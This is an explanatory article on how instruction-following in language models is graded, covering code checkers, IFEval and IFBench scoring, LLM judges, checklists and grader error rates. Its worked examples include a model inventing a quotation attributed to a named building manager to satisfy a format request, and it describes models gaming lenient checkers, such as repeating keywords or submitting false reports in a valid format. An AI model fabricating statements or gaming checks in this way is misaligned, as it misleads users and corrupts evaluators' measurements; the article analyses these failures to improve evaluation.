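# Grading Instruction Following: Multi-Constraint Requests, Invented Details and Disagreement with Human Judges

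## What a multi-constraint request asks of a grader

Instruction-following evaluation means checking whether a language model did what a user told it to do. In most real requests, users specify more than a topic. They also ask for a certain length, layout or tone, or for a summary that stays within a supplied document. Each explicit requirement is a constraint, and a request with several is a multi-constraint request. Companies and researchers grade thousands of responses to such requests to compare models and, increasingly, to train them.

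Take a property company's notice to its tenants. The lift will be out of service from 3 to 7 March while contractors replace the motor. They will work from 9:00 to 17:00, and anyone who needs help with the stairs should telephone the building manager, Ms Harlow. A tenant pastes the notice into a chatbot and asks for a summary in exactly three bullet points, under 60 words, in a formal tone, with one quotation from the building manager. The notice contains no quotation from Ms Harlow or anyone else. The model produces this:

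> - The lift will be out of service from 3 to 7 March while contractors replace its motor.
> - Work will take place between 9:00 and 17:00 each day.
> - Residents requiring assistance should telephone the building manager, Ms Harlow, who stated: "We regret the inconvenience and appreciate your patience."

This response has three bullets, 47 words, a formal tone and a quotation that the model made up. It earns full marks if the last constraint asks only for words in quotation marks attributed to the manager. If the manager must have said those words, it earns three out of four, or zero under a rule that fails the whole response for one missed constraint. Some scoring rules also deduct points for an invented detail separately from the constraints, which gives yet another grade.

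### Who can check what

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, sorts graders into code, models and people. A code checker is a program that tests one constraint by a fixed rule. It can count the bullets or the words, costs almost nothing to run, and returns the same result every time. But it is brittle. A program that looks for hyphens at the start of a line will fail a good list that uses round bullets.

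Code can also check the quotation by searching the notice for the quoted words. They aren't there, so the response fails. But whoever wrote the checker has to have thought of including this search. A checker that only looks for a pair of quotation marks passes the response, and one that requires an exact match would also fail a genuine quotation if the model had dropped a comma.

No fixed rule settles whether a tone is formal, so that constraint goes to a judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's response. The judge often works from a checklist, which breaks the request into separate yes-or-no questions. Rubric is the broader term for written criteria, which are often weighted and may also cover quality and accuracy. A judge that is given the notice can also check the quotation against it. According to Anthropic, a judge's verdicts can vary between runs and need to be calibrated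 against human judgments.

Model judges are weakest roughly where code can't help. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench* that judges verify numerical and format constraints better than style. Even on countable constraints, judges can be far too generous. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models five code-checkable instructions at once. Code checks showed that 57% of responses met all five, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model acting as judge, put the figure at 82%. It makes sense to use code for every constraint it can check, but that still leaves many for a judge. In the part of *ComplexIF* devoted to tone, audience and the like, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) could check only 2,044 of 10,003 checklist items with programs and left the rest to a judge.

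A person can check all four constraints, though this is slow and somewhat expensive, and can also call Ms Harlow to ask whether she said it. Most studies of automated graders use human labels as the standard. A human label is an annotator's verdict on one constraint or claim.

The number of constraints to check depends on how the request is divided. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges, sorts constraints into eight types by the kind of checking they need. By its definitions, the word limit is numeric and the tone is style. The quotation is a "component", something the response must include, and arguably also a matter of "faithfulness", since it should come from the notice. In the benchmark, 64 of the 653 constraints have more than one type. If the checklist has separate items for including a quotation and for taking it from the notice, the tenant's request has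 five items and the summary meets four of them. The same response has now scored 100%, 75% and 80%, without any disagreement about the facts.

### Two scores from one set of verdicts

Suppose a model answers m requests with n constraints each, and let s(i,j) be 1 if response i meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. Harada and colleagues give the two standard scores, which they base on earlier benchmarks, in this form:

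- constraint-level score = (1/mn) × the sum of s(i,j) over all responses and constraints
- prompt-level score = (1/m) × the sum, over responses, of the product s(i,1) × s(i,2) × … × s(i,n)

The product is 1 only when every verdict in it is 1, so the prompt-level score is the share of requests for which the model met every constraint. On the strict reading of "quotation", the tenant's summary scores 0.75 at constraint level and 0 at prompt level.

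The share of requests a model fully satisfies drops further below the share of constraints it meets as requests add constraints. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, it meets all five constraints in a request about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and all ten about 35% of the time. To fully satisfy 90% of five-constraint requests, it would have to meet each constraint about 98% of the time.

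Measured results show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues found that models satisfied 90.6% of individual checklist items on average, but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of whole tasks, which averaged 6.8 items each. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, set many more rules for a short essay, such as required words, forbidden words and an exact closing sentence, and checked them all with code. Claude Sonnet 5 produced a perfect response 94% of the time with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and never with 80. If misses are independent, a model that misses only about one rule in 28 will follow all 40 rules 24% of the time.

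Independence is mostly a fair assumption. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints and found an average correlation of 0.067 between failing one constraint and failing another, where 0 means no association. Harada and colleagues tested, mostly on 2024 models, whether multiplying the success rates for individual instructions predicts the prompt-level score. When they used rates measured with all the instructions present, the prediction missed the true score by 0.04 for five instructions and 0.02 for ten. When they used rates measured for each instruction alone, it missed by 0.21 and 0.34. The multiplication therefore works, but the 90% has to be measured with all the instructions present. In their coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule,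 and 20% of the time alongside five others.

Studies disagree somewhat about how general this crowding effect is. Vasileva found that the per-constraint success rate falls by about 8% of its value with each added constraint. Xu and colleagues saw no such decline between one constraint and three. Their task selection may explain part of the difference, because they kept a task only if a strong model met all its constraints within eight attempts, which would tend to remove tasks whose constraints clash.

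Which score is better depends on the purpose. A tenant who wants to pin the summary up in the lobby needs all four constraints met, and the prompt-level score reflects that need more closely. A developer who wants to know what to fix learns little from a prompt-level score of zero. Anthropic's guide allows a weighted total with a threshold, a rule that every grader must pass, or a hybrid of the two.

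### Unfaithful, untrue and non-compliant

A response is faithful if the source supplied with the request supports what it states, and factual if what it states is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both as tests on the individual claims in an answer. An answer fails on faithfulness if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness if it makes a claim that the reference contradicts, or if a specific claim such as a name or date is untrue.

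The faithfulness and factuality tests usually agree. A correct answer with nothing added passes both, and an answer that adds a false detail or contradicts the reference fails both. The tests disagree when an answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks, which makes it unfaithful but still factually correct.

Suppose Ms Harlow did say those words to a neighbour that morning. The quotation is then true but unfaithful, because it isn't in the notice and the model had no way of knowing she said it. If she never said them, the quotation is both false and unfaithful, which makes it an invented detail in the full sense. Conversely, if the notice misprints the date as 3 March and the contractors arrive on 10 March, a summary that repeats "3 March" is faithful but false.

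Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is normally the right thing to grade in a summary. They object to question-answering tests that are meant to measure factual correctness but label every true elaboration as a hallucination.

Violating a constraint is different from inventing a detail. A fourth bullet point would violate the tenant's request without inventing anything, whereas the made-up quotation meets the request, read literally, but attributes an invented statement to a named person. A more honest response would give the same three bullets without the quotation and add that the notice doesn't contain one. That response meets three of the four constraints and scores zero at prompt level, while a checker that looks only for quotation marks gives the fabricated version 100%. Fabricated responses will likewise outscore honest ones whenever a required format can't be filled honestly.

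Researchers do not distinguish these terms consistently. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts failure to follow the user's instructions as a "faithfulness hallucination", so the fourth bullet and the fake quotation get the same label. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlapping classifications as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. A published "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors it includes.

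### Grading the grader

Graders make two kinds of mistake. A false pass is a verdict that a constraint is met, or a claim sound, when it is not. A false fail is the reverse. Suppose 25 models answer the tenant's request, which gives 100 constraints to check, and a judge and a human annotator both go through them. The numbers are invented:

| | Human label: met | Human label: violated |
|---|---|---|
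| **Judge: met** | 82 | 9 (false passes) |
| **Judge: violated** | 3 (false fails) | 6 |

The judge agrees with the human on 88 of 100. This is only slightly better than the 85% a program would score by printing "met" every time.

Precision and recall show the problem when violations are the target class. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are real violations, 6 out of 9, or 67%. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge catches, 6 out of 15, or 40%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.50. F1 depends heavily on which class is the target. For "met" constraints, the same judge has an F1 of 0.93, and the program that marks every constraint "met" without reading anything gets 0.92.

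In MCJudgeBench, human annotators labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. That beats 8 of the 11 reported judge runs, and the best run reached only 85.8%. Lee and colleagues therefore also give macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels (yes, partial and no). The always-yes judge would get about 0.31 on this measure and the weakest real run got 0.44, so the judges were detecting something that accuracy had hidden.

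Kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. In the table, the judge's grade is "met" 91% of the time and the human's is "met" 85% of the time, so the expected chance agreement is 0.91 × 0.85 + 0.09 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79. The observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.44 using the unrounded chance agreement. The program that always outputs "met" has a kappa of exactly 0.

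Kappa has its own trap, since it depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. Pairs of judges in the ComplexIF study agreed on 94% to 96% of items, with a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.64, because about nine items in ten passed under any judge. Wen and colleagues report 95% agreement between their human annotators in a cross-checking round, and a kappa of 0.87. Raw agreement is practically identical, so the whole difference comes from the chance term. (The same annotation project had started at a kappa of 0.67, a reminder that human labels take work before they deserve to be the standard.)

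Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa on these grounds, and to accuracy and F1 as well. They recommend averaging the recall on each class, which gives the invented judge in the table 0.68 and the always-"met" program 0.50. They choose this measure because a judge that errs at the same rates on two models multiplies the true difference between their violation rates by a factor equal to its recall on violations minus its rate of false fails. For the invented judge that factor is 0.40 − 0.035, or about 0.36, so a real gap of ten percentage points would show up as fewer than four.

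## Checking constraints with code

Most code checkers are only a few lines long. These three, in pseudocode, cover a word limit, a required keyword and a request for JSON, a notation for data that other programs can read:

```
word_limit(text, limit):
    words = text split at spaces and line breaks
    pass if the number of words < limit

keyword_count(text, keyword, minimum):
    hits = places where keyword occurs in text, ignoring capitals
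    pass if the number of hits >= minimum

json_format(text):
    delete the code fence around text, if there is one
    parse what remains as JSON
    pass if the parser reports no error
```

Programmers who write these checks have to make choices that the user never thought about, such as what counts as a word. A person counts 47 words in the tenant's summary, but `word_limit` counts 50 because it splits the text at spaces and counts the three bullet hyphens as words. A program that counts unbroken runs of letters and digits ignores the hyphens but splits "9:00" and "17:00" in two, which gives 49. The summary passes under all three counts when the limit is 60. If the tenant had asked for fewer than 50 words, one reasonable program would fail the summary and another would pass it.

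Suppose the tenant also wants the word "lift" to appear twice. `keyword_count` counts "lifts", which most people would accept, but also "shoplifting", which they wouldn't. Matching only whole words excludes both.

A JSON parser is stricter than a human reader in some ways, since it rejects a whole response over one stray comma. That is usually right, because someone who asks for JSON probably wants to feed it to a program that would reject it too. But the parser is much looser in other ways. A bare number is valid JSON, and so is a sentence of ordinary prose in double quotation marks, so `json_format` passes both. If the user needs particular fields, the checker must include a test for them.

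Sentences and bullets need definitions too. A program that splits at every full stop counts an extra sentence in "Ms. Harlow". The test file that Google Research published with IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, shows how the benchmark counts both. A line counts as a bullet if it starts with an asterisk or a hyphen, with or without a space after it. A line that starts with a full stop doesn't count, and neither does an asterisk mid-sentence or a row of three asterisks between paragraphs. The sentence tests use strings of x's with four sentence-ending punctuation marks, and each string counts as four sentences.

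### IFEval, strict and loose

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval entirely from checks like these. They wanted scores that other teams could reproduce and that didn't depend on how good a grading model was. They chose 25 types of constraint that a simple program can test, such as a minimum number of sentences, forbidden words, a postscript, all capitals, no commas or an exact closing phrase. To write the 541 prompts, they attached one to three random constraints to a basic task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand.

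"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" acknowledges that "very few instructions are 100% verifiable objectively and automatically". In its example, a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the words after "P.S." in bold. The raw text then has asterisks around those words, so an exact comparison fails a response that a reader would pass.

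IFEval therefore reports two scores. The strict score runs each checker once, on the response as it stands. The loose score runs it on eight versions and passes the constraint if any version passes. According to the scoring code that Google Research released, the versions are:

- the full response
- the response without its first line
- the response without its last line
- the response without its first and last lines
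- each of those four with every asterisk deleted

Deleting the first line removes introductions like "Sure, here it is:", and deleting the last removes closings like "Hope it helps." This reduces false fails but adds false passes, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because a deleted line may be part of the answer. Suppose a model gives the tenant four bullets when the request said exactly three. The strict check fails the response, but the loose check deletes the last bullet, counts three and passes it. Five bullets also pass, because the loose check can delete both the first and the last. A summary over the word limit passes if deleting its first or last line brings it within the limit.

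The code can also produce false passes because it tries the eight versions separately for each constraint, so two constraints can pass on different versions of the same response. Say a request asks for at least 50 words and no commas. The model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line and then 48 words without a comma. The full response has 52 words, which satisfies the first constraint, and the response without its first line has no commas, which satisfies the second. The code counts the prompt as fully met, although none of the eight versions meets both constraints.

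In the original tests, GPT-4's prompt-level score was 76.89% on the strict test and 79.30% on the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.07% and 46.95%. Across the 541 prompts, trimming therefore changed the verdict on 13 of GPT-4's responses and 21 of PaLM 2 S's, but someone would have to read those responses to learn how many deserved to pass. A comment in the code calls the loose test an "upper bound". The loose score can't be lower than the strict score, since the full response is always among the eight versions checked. However, it could still be lower than the share of responses a careful reader would pass, because trimming lines and asterisks doesn't correct other kinds of false fail.

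### New constraint types, lower scores

By 2025, IFEval scores had little room left to improve. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues note in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that some models with only two billion parameters scored over 80%. Dong, Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9% in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025).

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned little beyond IFEval's 25 types of constraint. The technical report on one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes generating training data from IFEval's own list. So Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts. The underlying tasks come from real chatbot conversations that had been held back from a public collection. Some of the new constraints look contrived, as they admit. One requires every Nth word to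 be in French, and another requires two statements for every question.

Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of the IFBench team works, lists OpenAI's o3 at 95.0 on IFEval and 69.3 on IFBench. Its own eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model fell from 82.4 to 28.9.

That gap is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because Pyatkin and colleagues picked challenging constraints, and a model that had never seen either benchmark might well do worse on IFBench. Two other results are more direct evidence. When the team added more of IFEval's own constraint types to a model's training, its IFEval score rose while its IFBench score moved much less. Models also did worse when they had trained on the right type of constraint but with different numbers from those in the test. For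 example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on that range. This suggests that some of what models learn is specific to the range they trained on, not just to the type of constraint.

Dong and colleagues kept IFEval's constraint types but varied the prompts. For each of the 541 prompts, they made ten "cousins" by rephrasing it, changing its numbers or task, or adding a harmless extra requirement, and they counted a success only if the model passed all ten. Passing ten times is harder than passing once even when the prompt stays the same, so they also ran each original prompt ten times. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of the original prompts when they were run once, 85.6% on all ten runs, and 71.0% across all ten cousins. Roughly two-thirds of the drop from 92.1% to 71.0% therefore comes from changing the prompt, and a third from random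 variation in sampling. Some of the cousins are harder than the originals, though. For example, "at least 400 words" can become "around 450 words", which leaves less room for error.

IFBench scores have risen a lot since then. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The 58 constraint types have been public since 2025, so models may now be overfitted to them, which is the problem IFBench was designed to detect with earlier constraints.

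Even with deterministic checkers, scores from different teams may not be comparable. Ai2 lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.4 on IFEval, but Dong and colleagues measured it at 74% or better on each of the 25 constraint types and above 90% on 21 of them. The most likely explanation is that the teams generated the responses or extracted the final answers differently. Teams also sample differently. For example, the model developer Liquid AI takes five responses per IFBench prompt and publishes the average loose score.

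### Longer lists of constraints

IFEval's prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MulDimIF*, tested 18 models on requests with up to eight, all of them checkable with code. They sort constraints into four categories: content, format, language and length. A Level I request draws on one category, a Level II request on two, and so on up to Level IV, with one or two constraints from each. Ye and colleagues used 300 requests per level and wrote checking code for every one. Averaged over the 18 models, the results are:

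| Level | Constraints per request | Average accuracy | Level I accuracy, multiplied out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1–2 | 80.8% | |
| II | 2–4 | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| III | 3–6 | 49.7% | 52.8% |
| IV | 4–8 | 36.8% | 42.7% |

The last column is a rough prediction. Each level adds one category with the same range of constraints, so if misses were independent and crowding had no effect, accuracy at Level IV would be about 0.808⁴. This multiplication accounts for most of the fall. The remaining three to six percentage points are consistent with the crowding effect that Harada et al. and Vasileva found, though the gap is too small to prove it.

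Models differed widely at the hardest level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82.7% at Level I to 55.0% at Level IV, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 64.7% to 12.0%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date even if the decline with difficulty isn't. Most models did best when the prompt included worked examples that obeyed the same kinds of constraint, and they tended to do worst when the requirements were written into running prose, as people usually write them.

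Some of the drop may come from errors in the checkers, which also compound. If each checker wrongly fails 1% of the constraints a model has met, a flawless response to an eight-constraint request has about an 8% chance of failing.

### Where the rule and the reader disagree

Loose scoring accepts the postscript in bold type, but it can't correct a checker that tests something other than what the prompt asked for. Dong and colleagues found several such cases in IFEval through their own review and reports from users. One prompt asks for the "#" character at least four times, but the original checker could only count the letters a to z. Another asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker's settings require fewer than six, so it fails any response that follows the prompt and can pass one that doesn't.

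They repaired these prompts before building their own benchmark on them, and they list the prompts they changed:

| Problem | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Prompt asks for all capitals or all lower case; checker also requires English | 29 |
| Prompt asks for two responses; checker also requires them to differ | 4 |
| Prompt says "at least" a number of sections; checker requires exactly that number | 1 |
| Prompt allows only one language but requires words from another | 3 |
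| Prompt contradicts the checker's settings | 5 |
| Typing error in the prompt | 1 |
| Constraints that no response can satisfy together | 6 |

That makes 49 of 541 prompts, or 9%, which overstates the error rate. The largest group hardly matters in practice, since a model that gets a question in English will nearly always answer in English, and a reader would also expect two jokes to be different. The five contradictions and six impossible combinations are more serious and make up 2% of the benchmark. An error of that size was negligible when GPT-4 scored 77%, but it is larger than the difference between o3's 95.0% and GPT-5's 95.9%.

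One of the impossible prompts asks the model to repeat the request word for word, including its commas, and also to avoid commas. Strict scoring fails every possible response. Loose scoring can pass one, because it can check the repetition on the full text and the comma ban on the text without its first line. In this case, the loophole leads to roughly the same verdict a sensible reader would reach.

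No published audit of IFEval or IFBench seems to count the code's wrong verdicts by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of responses. Before IFBench's release, annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt, and the team looked for cases where a model could satisfy only the task or only the constraint. These checks guard against bad prompts but give little evidence that the 58 new programs correctly test the constraints they were written to check.

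Code also passes responses that a reader would fail. One IFEval prompt offers three set phrases, among them "My answer is no", and says to "just choose one". Google's tests for this type of constraint pass a response that gives the phrase and then adds two sentences about being a chatbot under development. They also pass a postscript followed by another question, although the instruction is to put the postscript at the end. The engineers evidently intended this leniency, since they wrote tests for it, but a user whose program expects one of the three exact phrases would count the first response as a failure.

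The more worrying false passes come from checkers that test only for a sign of what the user wants, such as the quotation marks around Ms Harlow's invented words. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model answers a maths problem by repeating the required keywords over and over.

Careful testing doesn't remove this kind of error, because it compares a checker with its own rule. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a format checker for the short reports that agents hand over at the end of a task. Its developers tried the checker on 133 prepared cases, including reports of exactly 180 words, which is the limit, and of 181. It handled all 133 correctly, accepting 30 valid reports, rejecting 93 invalid ones, and returning "unresolved" for ten cases with missing evidence, a sensible option that IFEval lacks. But an agent could still pass with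 a false report in the correct format because, as the developers point out, none of this validates what the reports claim.

### Which way checkers err

Some neighbouring fields have the kind of audit that IFEval and IFBench lack. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official graders of several AI agent benchmarks by running specially written right and wrong solutions through them. In Agents' Last Exam, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks after the auditors removed part of the reference solution. The audit found errors in both directions, but most came from graders being too lenient.

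These figures are the shares of tasks with at least one confirmed flaw, found by people and models looking for flaws. The share of ordinary responses graded wrongly could be much lower. Agent tasks are also far more complicated than counting bullets, so it would be a mistake to apply the figures to IFEval.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, most of which concern graders that supply the reward in training. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference answer err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most such errors to differences in language, formatting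 and notation.

Small choices in a checker's software have large effects on its results. One audit in the review ran four configurations of widely used maths checkers on rewritten answers that were provably equivalent to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have been able to handle.

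Test suites for computer programs mostly make the opposite error of accepting wrong code, because they run it on a limited set of cases. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled. The attacker was deliberately searching for weaknesses, so this figure overstates how often wrong code from an honest attempt would pass.

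Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it uses rules, tests or a model. Nearly all their figures for code come from mathematics and programming, and none covers checks on word counts, tone or bullets, but the reasoning probably carries over. A checker that looks for one exact form, such as a closing phrase, will tend to fail good responses, as maths checkers do. One that looks for a sign, such as a keyword or a pair of quotation marks, will tend to pass bad ones, as a test suite with too few tests does. Counting checks can err either way. A checker that wrongly counts a hyphenated word as two can fail a good response by pushing it over a maximum, or pass a bad one by bringing it up to a minimum.

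## Checking constraints with a language model and a checklist

A program can count the words in a reply, but it can't tell whether the reader is a child. Suppose an observatory receives this letter: "Why does the Moon change shape? From Ida, age 8." A member of staff pastes it into a chatbot with these instructions:

> Answer this letter in under 80 words. If the reader is a child, avoid jargon and suggest something to try at home. End with an invitation to our open evening on 12 June.

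The model writes:

> Dear Sir or Madam, the Sun always lights half of the Moon. As the Moon orbits the Earth, its elongation changes, so we see more or less of the lit half. You can observe this at home by noting the position of the terminator each night for a month. We hope you will join us at our open evening on 12 June at 7 pm.

Few eight-year-olds know the words "elongation" (the angle between the Moon and the Sun in the sky) or "terminator" (the line between the Moon's bright and dark parts).

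### From request to verdicts

The first step is to break the request into a checklist:

1. Does the reply explain why the Moon changes shape?
2. Is it under 80 words long?
3. If the reader is a child, does it avoid jargon?
4. If the reader is a child, does it suggest something to try at home?
5. Does it end with an invitation to the open evening on 12 June?

Next, the grading program sends the judge each question with the request and the response, and usually tells it to give a short explanation before its verdict. A competent judge would answer yes, yes, no, yes, yes. The program then combines the verdicts into a score. The observatory never mentioned 7 pm, but no question covers the starting time, so this invented detail doesn't lower the model's score.

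The judge needs the request as well as the response to answer conditional questions, because only Ida's letter shows that the reader is a child. Some graders leave the request out. The published prompt in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the judge only the constraint and the response. With that prompt, a judge given a reply to "Sir or Madam" might well decide that the condition didn't apply. The checklist's author can prevent this by settling the condition in advance: "The reader is eight years old. Does the reply avoid jargon?" If an adult had written the letter, questions 3 and 4 should come off the list. Otherwise a judge that applied them literally would answer yes to both, and the model would get two of its five points for constraints that didn't apply.

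The judge can answer the questions one at a time or all together, and answering them together is cheaper. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on eight general-purpose models. Of the four that reason at length before answering, three did slightly better with the whole checklist and one, Gemini 3 Pro, did about equally well either way. The other four did better with one question at a time. No model's average F1 differed by more than 0.03 between the two methods, so the choice will often depend on cost.

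A checklist takes more work than asking for a mark out of five, but graders agree more when they use one. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had three language-processing experts grade the same responses twice, first on a scale of 1 to 5 and then with yes-or-no questions. The experts agreed more on the answers than on the scores, particularly for the harder requests.

### Adding up the verdicts

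There are at least four ways to combine the verdicts, and they treat the reply to Ida very differently:

| Method | Score for the reply | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4 of 5, or 80% | Meeting many constraints, including easy ones |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | Missing nothing |
| Priorities | Pass or fail, depending on how important the jargon rule is | Getting the essentials right |
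| Dependencies | 3 of 6, or 50% | Getting conditions and early steps right |

InFoBench uses a plain average, which Qin and colleagues call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR). This is the constraint-level score, adapted to requests with different numbers of questions:

DRFR = (requirements met in the whole benchmark) / (questions in the whole benchmark)

Because the ratio pools all the questions, requests with long checklists count for more. InFoBench's "Hard Set" has 248 of the 500 requests but 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, so it has 69% of the weight in the score. The alternative is to score each request separately and then average those scores. If a model meets both requirements of one request and four of the eight in another, it scores 60% with pooling and 75% with averaging.

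How the author divides a request into questions also implicitly weights its parts. One InFoBench request is for ten hotel reviews followed by a two-sentence summary. Three of its eight questions are about the summary, and only one is about starting each review with "CUSTOMER" and a number. Omitting the summary therefore loses three points, while omitting the prefix loses one. The summary may be three times as important, but this weighting doesn't seem to be a deliberate choice. *TOWER* (2024) tries to weight InFoBench's questions deliberately by arranging them in a tree.

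All-or-nothing scoring, which gives the prompt-level score, avoids the need to weight the constraints. Park, Song and colleagues (2025) use it in *TRUEBench*, Samsung's benchmark of workplace tasks. But a reply that fails only because of one difficult word scores the same as an empty reply.

*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese requests in which each requirement is either primary or secondary. A response that misses any primary requirement fails. Otherwise its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × A, where A is the share of secondary requirements it meets, and it passes if the score is above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues based that threshold on user feedback.

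If the explanation is the only primary requirement in Ida's case, the reply meets three of the four secondary ones, scores 0.875 and passes. If the observatory considers the jargon rule primary, the reply fails. The method is also stricter than it looks, because a response can miss one secondary requirement if there are three to five, but none if there are only one or two, and CFBench requests have 2.4 on average.

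GPT-4o met 88.6% of CFBench's constraints, passed 73.5% of requests under the priority rule, and met every constraint in 65.3% of requests. DeepSeek-V3 scored very slightly higher on the first two measures and very slightly lower on the third. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it graded its own responses.

Dependencies matter when one requirement makes sense only if the model has met another. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built ComplexBench around this idea. Its 1,150 requests combine constraints in several ways:

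- *And*: the response must meet several constraints at once.
- *Chain*: the model must complete tasks in order, and a later task may depend on the result of an earlier one.
- *Selection*: a condition determines which instructions apply.
- *Nested*: one of these structures contains another.

Each structure gets its own yes-or-no question in addition to those for the constraints. For Ida's letter, the extra question is whether the model recognised that the reader is a child. "Dear Sir or Madam" suggests it didn't, so the two questions that depend on this one also count as failed. The model had earned a point for suggesting something to try at home, but it loses that point because the activity was meant for an adult. Only three of the six questions count as passed. This seems closer to what the staff wanted, though the model loses half the marks for one misjudgement.

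A model can also choose the right branch by luck, so ComplexBench rewrote the conditions to make each position in the list of branches correct equally often. ComplexBench also examined 300 everyday and 300 professional requests from a large chatbot service, and found conditional and nested instructions mostly in the professional ones. For everyday requests, a plain average probably loses little by ignoring dependencies.

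### Who writes the checklist

A judge checks only the items on its checklist, so a fault in the checklist can distort the score of every model tested. Some of the worst faults come from leaving out requirements that users don't think to state. Park and colleagues give an example from an older benchmark, in which a user wants two English sentences translated into Chinese. The checklist requires only that the response contain nothing but the translation and that it write the numbers in Chinese, so a translation that leaves out the second sentence would pass. Park and colleagues also require the response to be in Chinese and not to add, remove or change any meaning.

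A subtler problem arises when one checklist question combines several constraints. One expert-written rubric for a list of hiking trails has a single question on whether each trail's name is in a bold, italic and underlined header. The model used only bold, so it failed the question, as it would have with no formatting at all. If the question were split into three, all-or-nothing scoring would still fail both responses, but an average would score the bold-only response higher.

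Other items are ambiguous. An easy InFoBench request for a hotel questionnaire includes a question on whether the result is "helpful", and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people will struggle to agree on what that means. The jargon rule has the same weakness. Most people would call "elongation" jargon in a letter to a child, but they might disagree about "orbits".

For TRUEBench, annotators wrote a first version of each checklist and then studied how various models responded, which revealed requirements they had overlooked. A language model looked for errors, unnecessary items and missing items, and people made the corrections. When Park and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o3 could predict which checklists people would change, it reached an F1 of only 0.610. Without the instruction to look for missing items, this fell to 0.328. Missing items were therefore probably the most common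 fault, and a model can't yet be trusted to find them without human help. (The test used a 2025 model, and current ones may do better.)

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, has 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. The same expert writes the prompt and its rubric, so nobody has to guess what the user meant, and other experts then review the rubric. Many of the prompts come at the end of long conversations, where the model still has to follow instructions from earlier turns or from the developer.

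He et al. use all-or-nothing scoring with o3-mini as the judge. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.9%. The researchers kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer failures than these scores suggest. They also avoided prompts that overlap with factuality, so the benchmark provides little evidence about invented details.

Training requires so many rubrics that having experts write them all is too expensive. He et al. trained a model to write rubrics using thousands of expert examples, then compared its output with rubrics that experts had written for other prompts. Training raised the model's F1 from 0.639 to 0.790. The checklist generator in the IF-CRITIC study looks far better, since people who inspected 1,000 of its test samples judged 99.29% of the items and 97.50% of the whole checklists correct.

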